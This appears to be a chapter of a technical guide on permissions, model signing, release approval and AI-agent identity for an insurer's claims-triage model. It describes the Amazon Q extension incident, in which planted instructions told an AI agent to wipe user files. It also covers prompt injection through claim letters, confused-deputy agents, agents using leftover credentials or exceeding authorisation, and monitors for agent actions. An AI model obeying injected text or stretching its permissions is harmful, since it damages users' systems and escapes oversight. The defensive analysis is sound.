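Unit 42's *Double Agents* found that another service agent, which Google attached by default to customers' AI agents, could read every storage bucket in a customer's project. This time Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the finding to 31 March.

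All three studies come from companies that sell cloud security products, and they describe tests rather than actual thefts. They still show that an administrator can't work out effective permissions only from the roles she assigned. She also has to list the accounts the vendor created, check what each one may do, and find out who can run code under them.

### The insurer's calculation

The insurer's administrator can now check the role table from the last section. She first lists the service accounts that people can reach, since most routes at the insurer go through them:

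- triage-training runs the training jobs. It reads claims data and writes weights to the folder of candidates.
- triage-serving runs the live model. It reads model files from the folders of candidates and released versions.
- triage-release runs a SageMaker pipeline that the release engineers use to automate their work. It can create models, update the endpoint and pass triage-serving.

Then she lists what each person may do and extends it.

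| Who | Granted | Added by extending |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Query the endpoint | Nothing |
| Three of the data scientists | Start training jobs; pass triage-training | Read claims data; write candidate weights |
| The fourth data scientist | The same, and pass triage-release | The same, and create models, update the endpoint, pass triage-serving and put any candidate into service |
| Approver | Read evaluations; approve or reject versions | Nothing, because approval no longer triggers a release |
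| Deployer | Create models; update the endpoint; pass triage-serving | Put any candidate into service |

The fourth data scientist helped build the release pipeline last year, and for that work she needed permission to pass the pipeline's role. When she finished, somebody removed her permission to update pipelines but left iam:PassRole. A search of her permissions for anything about endpoints or deployment would not find it.

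Her calculation takes two rounds, and a third adds nothing:

1. She can start a training job and pass either role to it. Under triage-training, the job's code can read claims data and write candidate weights. Under triage-release, it can create models, update the endpoint and pass triage-serving.
2. With those permissions, she can create a model from any file that triage-serving can read and put it behind the endpoint. This includes a candidate she trained herself.

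She can therefore deploy a doctored model on her own. She needs no approval because creating a model directly from a file skips the registry. The log would record the endpoint change under triage-release, and her name would appear only on a training job.

The administrator should remove her permission to pass triage-release. Removing her permission to start training jobs would also close the route, but it would stop her from doing her work. Another denial of UpdateEndpoint would change nothing, since her identity never makes that request.

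The administrator then has to recalculate from the granted permissions instead of crossing items off the extended list, because an item on that list might still be reachable another way. In the first round, the data scientist gains access to claims data and the ability to write candidate weights. The second round adds nothing. She can no longer deploy, and her effective permissions match those of the other three. To confirm this, the administrator can try to start a training job under triage-release from a test account with the same permissions, which AWS should refuse.

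By the recalculation, however, a doctored model needs only two people, not the three in the role table. The insurer had brought in claims managers as the third person, but a release engineer can create a model from an unapproved candidate. Any of the eight pairs of a data scientist and a release engineer can therefore still produce a doctored model without a claims manager.

To restore it, the administrator limits triage-serving to the folder of released files and has a separate program copy each version there after a claims manager approves it. A release engineer who points the endpoint at an unapproved candidate gets an error, because the live model's account can't read the file. The minimum rises to three people, and the number of groups that could do it returns to 16. This assumes that none of the eight people can edit the copying program or write to the released folder, and that the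 release engineers can't supply weights some other way, such as inside the software container that runs the model.

| Set-up | Fewest people needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 1 | The fourth data scientist |
| Without her permission to pass triage-release | 2 | 8 pairs |
| With triage-serving limited to released files as well | 3 | 16 groups of three |

These figures leave out the platform administrator, who can still assign herself any role. Removing any single permission doesn't fix that. She also runs the calculation, so someone else should run it from time to time, using an account that can read permissions but not change them.

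The result can change even if no employee's role does. If an engineer gave triage-training permission to update the endpoint, perhaps to test a new version automatically, all four data scientists would immediately be able to deploy. The insurer should repeat the calculation whenever a service account gains a permission, as well as when someone joins or changes jobs.

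## Approving and carrying out a model change

Putting a doctored model into service now takes three of the insurer's staff: a data scientist, a claims manager and a release engineer. This protects the insurer only if all three deal with the same file. The claims manager's approval gives no protection if someone can alter the file afterwards.

### From request to rollback

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
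|---|---|---|
| Request | A data scientist | States what should change, why, and which data the job will use |
| Training | triage-training, in a job she starts | Writes a file of candidate weights |
| Evaluation | A service account used only for testing | Runs the candidate on claims that training did not use, and reports the results with the file's digest |
| Signing | The service account that registers models | Signs the digest and enters the version in the registry as pending |
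| Approval | A claims manager | Reads the report and approves or rejects that digest |
| Verification | The program that copies released files | Checks the signature, digest and approval, then copies the file to the released folder |
| Staged release | A release engineer | Sends the version a small share of claims, and later all of them |
| Rollback, if needed | The release engineer on call | Restores an earlier released version |

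Evaluation comes before signing, so someone who can write candidate files could swap the file between the two steps. To prevent this, the evaluation report includes the digest of the tested file, and the registering account signs only a file with that digest. The data scientists must not be able to edit the evaluation program or its test claims. Otherwise one of them could make a bad version look good, and it would pass every later check.

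The US National Security Agency and six partner agencies recommend several of these steps in joint guidance (NSA, 2024). They advise fully evaluating an updated model before it goes back into service, storing a hash of every release in a tamper-proof place, and having a quick way to restore the last known good state. The guidance is for organisations that run models built by others, but these three recommendations apply just as well to a model trained in-house.

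### How model signing works

An attacker who can replace both a model and the digest stored beside it can make the two match. A signature guards against this by tying the digest to an identity the attacker does not control.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a specification for signing models, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on it, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a model usually consists of several files, so the software hashes each one, lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. If one byte of a listed file changes, its hash changes too and the check fails.

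The recommended way to sign uses Sigstore, a free set of signing tools. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The signing program presents an identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. The authority issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where anyone can look them up.
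4. The certificate and proof of the log entry are stored with the model.
5. Whoever verifies the model later supplies the identity and identity provider they expect, and the software compares these with the certificate.

As with workload identity federation, there is no long-lived key to steal. The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Strangers can also obtain certificates in their own names, so a check that accepted any valid signature would be nearly useless.

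A public log reveals when the insurer releases models and which account signs them. A company that doesn't want to disclose this can use the same OpenSSF software with an ordinary key pair, but it must then guard a long-lived private key again.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that a program with a particular identity signed these exact files. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A model trained on poisoned claims data still gets a valid signature.

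Sigstore suggests that the training workflow sign each model automatically when saving it. If the insurer did this, anyone who could start a training job could obtain a signature, which would show where the model came from but not that anyone had tested it. The insurer's registering account therefore signs a model only after evaluation.

Old versions keep their valid signatures, so the copying program also has to check the registry for a current approval. Otherwise, somebody could release one with a known fault.

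Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. The log cannot stop the insider, but it keeps a public entry that someone can find. The insurer expects about one new model a week, so comparing the log with the list of requests would take a few minutes.

A signature on a model file also does not show which model produced a given answer. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft, an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, that Sigstore signs stored model files but does not cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype, running on its production systems, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless glitch.

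### One retraining, Monday to Thursday

At 9 a.m. on Monday, one of the insurer's data scientists files a request to retrain on last week's settled claims and starts the job. By early afternoon, the job has produced a candidate model. The evaluation program runs it on 20,000 older claims, 100 of which mention an injury. The candidate matches the final human decision on 91.4 per cent of the claims, compared with 91.0 per cent for the live version. It refers 98 of the 100 injury claims to a human, while the live version refers all 100. The registering account signs the candidate and enters it as pending.

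On Tuesday at 10 a.m., a claims manager spends most of her 20 minutes on the two missing referrals. Both letters mention injury only to say that nobody was hurt, so she approves the version. A manager who had looked only at the accuracy figure would also have approved it, but without knowing whether the two letters should have been referred.

The copying program recomputes the file's digest, confirms that it matches the signed and approved one, and copies the file. At 11 a.m. a release engineer starts sending 5 per cent of claims to the new version, which comes to 10,000 claims over the next 24 hours.

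How much the insurer can learn from this trial depends on what it counts. The model normally refers 10 per cent of claims, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 should go to a human, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Suppose the new version had stopped referring injury claims and the evaluation had missed it. About 50 of the 10,000 claims would mention an injury, so total referrals would fall to about 950. That is 1.7 standard deviations below normal, and a busy engineer could easily put it down to chance. A separate count of injury claims would show that none of the 50 had been referred, when all of them should have been. The fault would have affected 50 claims in a day, compared with 1,000 if every claim had gone to the new version.

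The referrals look normal. The engineer raises the share to half on Wednesday and to all claims on Thursday at 11 a.m.

### Prompts and filters

The insurer can't treat all 240 changes this way, because a two-day staged release for each would take 480 days a year. Running several at once would fit them in, but it would make it hard to tell which change had caused a problem.

Engineers therefore tend to want prompts, filters and thresholds exempted. They have a reasonable case, because a colleague can read a prompt and anyone with the right access can reverse it in a minute. But the edit to Grok's prompt was also readable and reversible, and it still reached the public.

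Filters are harder to judge because a missing filter produces no error. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' platforms. The gap lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic had to correct an earlier risk rating of "very low". The gap did not involve a change to any model's weights, so a rule covering only new weights would have missed it.

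It makes more sense to choose the route by how much a change affects the model's answers than by the type of file it edits. Before a setting goes live, the insurer can run its 20,000 test claims under the old and new settings and count the answers that differ. A limit of 1 per cent would not catch the loss of every injury referral, which would change only 0.5 per cent of answers. The claims managers therefore also need to list the claim types for which any changed answer requires the full sequence.

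| Change | Second person | Release |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or adapters | Approves before release | Two days, in stages |
| Setting that changes at least 1 per cent of test answers, or any answer on a listed claim type | Approves before release | Two days, in stages |
| Removing a filter, or running it in fewer places | Approves before release | Two days, in stages |
| Any other prompt, filter, threshold or routing change | Approves before release | 5 per cent of claims for an hour, then all |
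| Restoring a released version | Reviews afterwards | All claims at once |

If 20 of the 188 setting changes need the longer route, staged releases take 144 days for those 20 and the 52 retrainings, plus 168 hours for the remaining setting changes, which fits comfortably in a year. The one-hour trial is weak because it covers only 5 per cent of an hour's traffic, or about 417 claims, and only two of them would mention an injury. It catches gross failures, such as a prompt that makes every answer blank, but other failures have to be found with the test claims.

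### Temporary elevation

The release engineers hold the deployment right all year but use it for only a few hours a week. Temporary elevation gives an engineer read-only access by default and grants her the deployment right for a limited time when she needs it. If each stage of a release takes an hour, the releases above need 384 hours a year (72 × 3 + 168), so each engineer would hold the right for 192 hours, or about 2 per cent of the year. A thief who stole her password at a random moment probably could not use it to change the model.

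*Access Governance Blueprint for AI Landing Zone* (Shukla, 2025) describes how this works on Microsoft's cloud. Normally, no person may write to production, and all changes go through an automated pipeline. Someone who needs an exception gives a reason, gets approval from a manager and the data's owner, and passes an extra login check. The access then expires automatically. At the insurer, a claims manager's approval of a change could also give the engineer the elevated access needed to make it, so nobody has to approve the same thing twice.

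The blueprint also makes an exception for the subscription owner, who has full control of every environment, including production. It only advises that people limit their use of this role. The insurer's platform administrator has an equivalent role. Making hers temporary too, and requiring a claims manager's approval to activate it, would help more than any change the insurer makes to the release engineers' access.

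### Emergency access

Emergencies call for different rules, because the second person may be asleep or the login system may be the thing that has failed. The insurer could allow three kinds of access:

| Access | Who may use it | Limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a released version | Release engineer on call | Versions in the released folder only | A claims manager, next working day |
| Change a setting without approval | Release engineer on call, if no approver answers within 15 minutes | 60 minutes; no new weights | A claims manager and the other engineer, next working day |
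| Emergency account | Platform administrator, if the identity provider is down | Four hours, then a new password | Someone outside the team, within a day |

The 60-minute access excludes new weights because no sensible night-time repair needs them. Training takes hours, and the previous version is already available. Without that exclusion, a data scientist and a release engineer could deploy a doctored model at night and bypass the claims managers.

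Emergency accounts are often called break-glass accounts. Shukla advises keeping their credentials in a vault, monitoring the accounts strictly, and exempting them from some of the usual login checks in case those checks are broken. An organisation's most powerful account may therefore be among the easiest to log in to once someone has its password, so opening the vault should immediately alert several people.

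A reviewer needs to establish whether the emergency was real and whether the engineer changed anything unrelated to it, and should also check that the access ended. Two emergencies a year is plausible for the insurer, but two a week would suggest that staff use the emergency route because the normal one is too slow.

### A rollback at two in the morning

The version released on Thursday handles scanned letters badly. Nobody found the fault because the staged release, which ran from Tuesday to Thursday, didn't include any. One of the applications sends them in a batch that starts every Saturday at 1:30 a.m.

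At 1:50 an alarm wakes the engineer on call. Referrals have dropped from 10 per cent of claims to 4 per cent. She logs in, confirms the drop, and sees that the model changed two days earlier. She starts the release pipeline with its restore option, which accepts only versions in the released folder. The pipeline checks the old version's signature and digest and confirms that nobody has withdrawn its approval. By 2:15 the old version is handling every claim.

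The fault lasted 45 minutes and affected about 6,250 answers. At the lower referral rate, around 375 claims that needed human review did not get it. Waiting until nine o'clock for an approver would have affected another 56,250 answers.

If the old version had also failed, she could have lowered the referral threshold so that every claim went to a human. The claims managers could approve that setting in advance because it is hard to abuse. But by nine o'clock, about 56,000 claims would be waiting for staff who normally see 20,000 a day.

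On Monday a claims manager reads the log and confirms that the engineer restored one version and changed nothing else. She has the 6,250 claims rerun through the restored version to find the missed referrals. She also marks Thursday's version as rejected, because it still has a valid signature and sits in the released folder, where another engineer could restore it by mistake. Some scanned letters are added to the evaluation set.

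### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker got an unapproved prompt into a public release of Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant. As far as AWS has disclosed, the attacker did not take over any employee's account. The affected product, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, had more than 950,000 installations, according to Red Hot Cyber. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the configuration of CodeBuild, the AWS service that automatically builds and tests the code.

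A companion bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how an outsider could get such a token. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository. If CodeBuild builds the proposal automatically, the proposed code runs on the build machine and can search its memory for the token. AWS found that an attacker had done this and, because the token had write access to the repository, had used it to add malicious code directly. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

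An attacker added code to Amazon's AI coding agent containing instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Red Hot Cyber's retelling of the attacker's account, the code went in on 13 July and the release followed on 17 July. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

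AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, specifies in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) that the code did run whenever the extension started, but the error made the code's call to the assistant fail. AWS reports no changes to customers' systems. It replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

Signing would not have prevented this, because the release process treated the malicious code like the rest of the release and would have signed it too. A hash helped only afterwards, when AWS published the one for version 1.84.0 so that customers could recognise that version.

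A read-only repository token would have stopped the attacker from adding the code, as would a rule requiring a second person to approve every change, including those made by service accounts. As a further safeguard, the insurer's copying program releases only digests that a claims manager has approved, even if the folder of candidates contains others. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary, and not to build strangers' proposals automatically.

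AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes a related mistake that turned up within months in four other repositories. A filter was supposed to let only trusted accounts trigger builds, but its pattern was too loose, much like the insurer's 40-repository rule. Researchers from the security company Wiz obtained an account number that passed the filter and showed that they could add code to one of the repositories. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours, checked its other public repositories, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

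### Two people for access to weights

Companies that train the most capable models mainly fear theft of the weights. The 2024 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends limiting access to a few privileged users under two-person control. Anthropic had called for something similar in an early post on securing frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems, and employees who needed temporary access would ask a coworker for it and give a reason.

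When Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Its accompanying report also mentions change management protocols. According to Anthropic's partly redacted risk report of February 2026, a second employee must approve each request for access to weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Limits on outgoing data make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to notice.

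The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these measures are meant to stop. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise protection against the employees who use the two-person system. The second approval probably still deters some of them, and it makes a stolen account less useful.

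These are Anthropic's own descriptions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, places leading AI companies at about Security Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. RAND's 2024 work on protecting model weights set much of the vocabulary. The commentary describes Level 3 as suited to defending against criminal groups and insider threats, but not against states.

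Guarding the weights also does little to control who can query a model. In spring 2026, according to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, without taking any weights. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse.

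### Whether approvers read what they approve

Critics of two-person approval argue that the second person soon stops reading. Anthropic's February report gives this some support. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, an AI coding agent that asks for permission before running unfamiliar commands. The company judges this human review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It says reviewers probably become careless because the overwhelming majority of reviews find nothing malicious. Most users also approve code changes automatically.

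Although a claims manager has 20 minutes for each change, she has the same problem with rare events as a developer who sees such requests all day. If one of the insurer's 240 yearly changes is bad, each manager sees a bad one about every two years. A manager who approved everything unread would be right 99.6 per cent of the time, so her record would look excellent.

Anthropic added a language model that reads a sample of the agent's actions. In early tests it caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks and did better on two smaller sets, but real attacks may be harder to spot. In ordinary use it raises about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removes common false alarms, but a researcher still has to read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

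The insurer can make it harder for managers to approve a model change without reviewing it. It could show the manager the claims whose answers changed, starting with the listed types, instead of a long report with an approval button at the end. The manager would then have to record whether the new answer is right for each of the first ten claims. Someone who had not read the claims could still guess, but an auditor could later check the manager's responses against them.

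The insurer could also plant one faulty change a month among the real ones. This would take the managers four hours a year between them, and each would see six planted faults a year instead of one real fault every two years. The results would let the insurer estimate how often the managers catch faults, though only roughly in the first year. If they caught 9 of the 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. A manager will approve a planted change sooner or later, so the copying program should hold a list of the planted changes' digests and block their release.

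## When an AI agent holds the permission

The insurer's service accounts run programs that do much the same thing every time. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next step, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do with a permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and use forgotten credentials to gain more access. The insurer's fourth data scientist kept a leftover permission to pass triage-release and probably never thought about it. If an agent running under her account were told to get a new version live by Friday, it might find and use that permission without anyone intending harm.

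Agents already do much of this work at the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work. The insurer's share is probably far lower, but it could easily have an agent start the weekly retraining.

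### Whose identity the agent uses

An AI agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a named person. An agent with its own identity has an account to which an administrator grants permissions, and it can work at night or after the employee who set it up has left. When an agent acts for a named person, it uses some of that person's access, and the log should show both names.

Many people give an agent their own password or run it on a laptop under their own login. NIST warns against both, because the agent then has all of the user's access and other systems can't tell the agent from the user. If a data scientist's agent started a training job, the log would list the job under her name.

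Acting for a person also gets difficult when an agent works for a team. Anthropic sells Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in shared channels on the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that when three engineers and a product manager are directing one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. Agents also schedule tasks for later and carry on after the person who asked has logged off. In both cases, the software can still record who asked for each task.

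### A token that names both

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a proposed internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for one party to use another's access. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, and the system that receives it treats the agent as the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent.

Suppose a data scientist asks an agent to start a retraining job. A delegated exchange goes like this:

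1. The agent's software receives a token that identifies the data scientist, called the subject token.
2. It sends this to the authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens, together with an actor token that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope, meaning the kind of access it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens. The subject token may include a "may_act" field naming who is allowed to act for the data scientist, and the server can check the agent against it.
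4. If its policy allows the request, the server issues a new token for the training service.

Decoded, the new token might contain the following, with invented names:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "aud": "https://training.insurer.example",
  "sub": "data-scientist-2@insurer.example",
  "scope": "start-training",
  "exp": 1791191400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "retraining-agent"
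  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the data scientist, and "act" identifies the agent acting for her. If the agent's software leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and any token it gets will name only her, with no "act" field to show the training service that an agent was involved.

The exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one. If the insurer cancels the data scientist's token a minute later, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the insurer's software passes the cancellation on. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* also describes refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain further access tokens for background work. An agent with a refresh token could keep acting for an employee hours after she has gone home, so the insurer should check that disabling her account also stops her agents.

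### The confused deputy

Suppose the insurer gives a claims analyst only the right to query the model, so that she can see how it would sort a difficult claim. The insurer also runs an agent in a shared channel. The agent has its own identity and the rights to both query and retrain the model.

The analyst thinks flood claims are distorting the results, so she asks the agent to retrain the model without them. The agent sends the request to the training service, which confirms that the agent has the right to retrain the model and starts the job. The log names only the agent, although the service would have refused the same request from the analyst.

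Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program has more access than the person asking and uses it on her behalf, and each check passes. Here, the new version still has to go through a claims manager and a release engineer before it reaches users. If the agent held the deployment right, the version might reach users without going through either of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a product manager who can't roll back a deployment directly but gets Claude Tag to do it.

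The remedy is to allow only what both the person and the agent may do. If E(*u*) is the user's effective permissions and E(*a*) is the agent's, then

allowed(*u*, *a*) = E(*u*) ∩ E(*a*)

| Who asks | Their rights over the model | The agent's rights | Allowed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims analyst | Query | Query, retrain | Query |
| Data scientist | Retrain | Query, retrain | Retrain |
| Nobody (a scheduled task) | None | Query, retrain | None |

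The analyst's retraining request now fails. The training service, or the server that issues its tokens, has to make this check. Telling the agent to refuse analysts would be much weaker, because someone might persuade the model to ignore the instruction. A token that names both parties supplies the information for the check, but the standard leaves the policy to each organisation. An organisation can test its policy by asking the agent for a training job from an account with only the query right and confirming that the training service refuses.

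Part of the problem returns when a request passes through more than one agent. Suppose the data scientist uses a helper agent that may only query the model, and the helper passes her request to the retraining agent. The token can record the helper in a second "act" field nested inside the first. Under the standard, however, a service must ignore earlier agents when deciding on access, so it considers only the data scientist and the retraining agent, even though the helper has no right to retrain. To keep the helper limited to querying, the server has to give it a token with a narrow scope and refuse to widen that scope at the next exchange.

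*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record and check a chain of actors. Both are drafts, so an organisation that links several agents today has to set its own rules.

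Intersection also fails to stop prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. A claimant could write in a letter that whoever processes it should start a retraining job. If a data scientist asked the agent to summarise that letter, the job would pass the check because she and the agent both hold the retraining right. A token limited to reading letters would block the job, so the insurer should issue tokens that each cover only one task.

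### Legitimate work that the intersection blocks

The weekly retraining may be the first job to stop working. If the agent starts it on a schedule at 2 a.m., no one has made a request, so the agent isn't allowed to do anything. The insurer can give the agent its own standing permission for that one job, with a fixed data source. An ordinary scheduled program would then do the job just as well, and more predictably.

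Separated permissions can also hinder careful approvers. Suppose a claims manager wants to test a candidate model on five more injury claims before approving it, but she has permission only to read evaluations, not to run them. The agent would have to refuse her request, and she might approve the model without the extra test. The better fix is to let approvers run the evaluation program, since that gives them no way to alter the model.

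Some requests need access that the person making them should never have directly. The analyst might ask how many of last week's claims mention an injury. To count them, the agent must read claims data that she isn't allowed to see, although the total reveals almost nothing about any customer. The insurer could build a small tool that reads the data and gives her only totals. But each such tool is a deliberate confused deputy, so it must be so limited that nobody can use it for anything else.

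### Microsoft, Anthropic and NIST

Microsoft supports both kinds of identity. Its interactive agents act for users with delegated permissions, and its autonomous agents use their own identity, with application permissions that an administrator grants. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) gives 1 May 2026 as their general availability date. Interactive agents come closer to the intersection and suit the analyst's requests, while autonomous agents suit the scheduled retraining.

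A Microsoft agent identity has no credentials of its own. An object called a blueprint creates it and obtains tokens for it, within the scopes that a user or administrator has consented to. The insurer therefore doesn't have to store a secret for each agent. But if one blueprint created both a retraining agent and a deployment agent, anyone who controlled the blueprint could probably act as either. If the insurer wants to separate the agents' rights, it needs to give them separate blueprints, with different people in charge of each.

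In shared channels, Claude Tag always acts under its own identity. Each private channel has a separate identity, while public channels in a workspace share one. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked" and presents this as an advantage. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it. In June 2026 the company said it planned to add a check so that Claude would act only if the channel's settings and the user's own permissions both allowed it. In direct messages, Claude already uses the individual's own account and connections.

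Until such a check exists, the insurer could give the retraining right only to the agent in a private channel limited to the four data scientists. Anyone who could add people to that channel could then grant them the retraining right, probably without realising it. Anthropic suggests limiting each channel's agent to what the channel's least-privileged member may do. On its Enterprise plans, administrators can also restrict who may call on Claude.

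An administrator can let Claude Tag use a customer's other systems by storing credentials with Anthropic, whose proxy attaches them to Claude's requests. Federated agent access is an alternative that needs no stored credential. It is workload identity federation in the opposite direction, with Anthropic issuing a signed token that is valid for ten minutes and whose subject names the customer's organisation and the agent. The customer's system checks the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry time and subject, then decides what the agent may do. Neither the model nor the isolated environment where it runs code receives the token. The subject doesn't name the person who asked, so a system that relies on it can't calculate the intersection.

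The subject check is the easiest one to get wrong. All customers' tokens come from the same issuer, so a system that skips this check could accept an agent from another company. The minimum version checks only the organisation, so it accepts every agent the insurer has, including those in unrelated channels. Anthropic says a customer on Google Cloud can instead grant a role to a single channel's agent. Anthropic also advises against letting an agent create new credentials, which might work outside Claude, and blocks such requests by default.

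NIST has so far mostly raised questions about AI agents' identity and permissions, and has yet to publish the practice guide it plans. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves what it does. One of their proposed test cases, agents in automated software deployment, is close to the insurer's problem. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still collecting more.

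### Whether an agent may approve a change

Few people would object to an agent requesting a model change, provided it can't flood the approvers. Reviewing ten requests a day, at 20 minutes each, would take a claims manager more than three hours. NIST compares flooding approvers with requests to attacks in which thieves send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. It mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. For example, a data scientist could approve a retraining plan once instead of confirming every step.

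An agent can also help with evaluation by looking for odd cases among the claims whose answers changed. It shouldn't be able to edit the test claims or the program that produces the official report. Letting an agent deploy versions that somebody has approved is fairly safe too, because the copying program blocks any others. During the insurer's 2 a.m. fault, it took 25 minutes after the alarm to restore the old version. An agent that restored it within a minute would have spared about 3,300 of the 6,250 affected answers, though a fixed script could do the same.

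People disagree about whether to automate approval. The case for automation starts with the shortage of human attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that involving a human in every interaction creates unnecessary overhead. SpruceID suggests that an agent's requests for more permission could go to a human or to another authorised agent. SpruceID has a commercial interest here because it sells digital identity software. But tired reviewers do approve things they haven't read, and an agent reads the last report of the day as thoroughly as the first.

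How much this matters depends on the number of changes. The insurer makes 240 a year, of which 72 need a two-day staged release and 168 are smaller. If an agent approved the smaller ones, the claims managers would save 56 hours a year, or could spend 67 minutes instead of 20 on each of the 72 larger ones. That would help, but the insurer can manage without it. A company with 100 times as many changes would need 8,000 hours of review a year, the work of about five full-time staff, and would have a much stronger reason to automate.

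Accountability is one reason to require a human approver. An Enterprise Security Tech article on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes compromised agents that have too much access and approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs. A commentator quoted in the article says every agent should have a human owner who signs off on what it may do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond what the companies had authorised.

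Independence is a stronger reason. If a checking agent misses one bad change in ten, a second, equally accurate checker whose mistakes were unrelated would reduce the misses to one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). Two copies of the same model, given the same report, will often make the same mistakes, so the rate could stay near one in ten. A hidden instruction in a claim letter could also fool both the agent that trained a version and the agent that approves it. A claims manager who read a letter telling her to approve the new model would probably become suspicious.

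The insurer should keep a human approver for all new weights, for any removal of a filter, and for setting changes large enough to need the two-day release. An agent could reasonably approve the smaller changes once it has caught planted faults at least as often as the claims managers do, as long as a manager reads a sample of its decisions. The approving agent should use a different model from any agent that proposes changes.

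The insurer's separation rule also has to account for who can edit each agent's instructions. Two agents with separate accounts look like two users, but an engineer who can edit the instructions of both can use the permissions of both. The calculation of effective permissions must therefore also count an agent's permissions as belonging to anyone who can edit its instructions. For example, a release engineer who could edit the approving agent's instructions could get her own setting changes approved without asking anyone.

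## Recording model changes

The cloud platform logs a retraining as separate requests from different accounts. Anyone trying to find out months later who agreed to a model change would have to piece together entries from a data scientist, several service accounts and a release engineer, and none of those entries would contain the reasons for the change. The insurer therefore keeps one change record for each of its 240 privileged model changes a year.

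### The change record

This is the completed record for the retraining that ran from Monday to Thursday. The names, dates and digests are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| Field | What to record | Entry for change 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The person who asked for the change | Data scientist 2 |
| Reason | Why, in a sentence or two | Weekly retraining on last week's settled claims |
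| Training data version | The name and digest of the exact dataset | settled-2026-09-13, digest 5c1e… |
| Old artifact digest | The file the endpoint served before | 9b40… |
| New artifact digest | The file it serves afterwards | e27d… |
| Evaluation result | The scores, and which test claims produced them | Test set 12. Agreement with human decisions: 91.4% (live version 91.0%). Injury claims referred: 98 of 100 (live version 100) |
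| Approver | The person who approved, with any note | Claims manager 1: both missing letters say nobody was hurt |
| Acting identity | The account that made the change on the platform | triage-release |
| Delegation | The person or agent that account acted for | Release engineer 1 |
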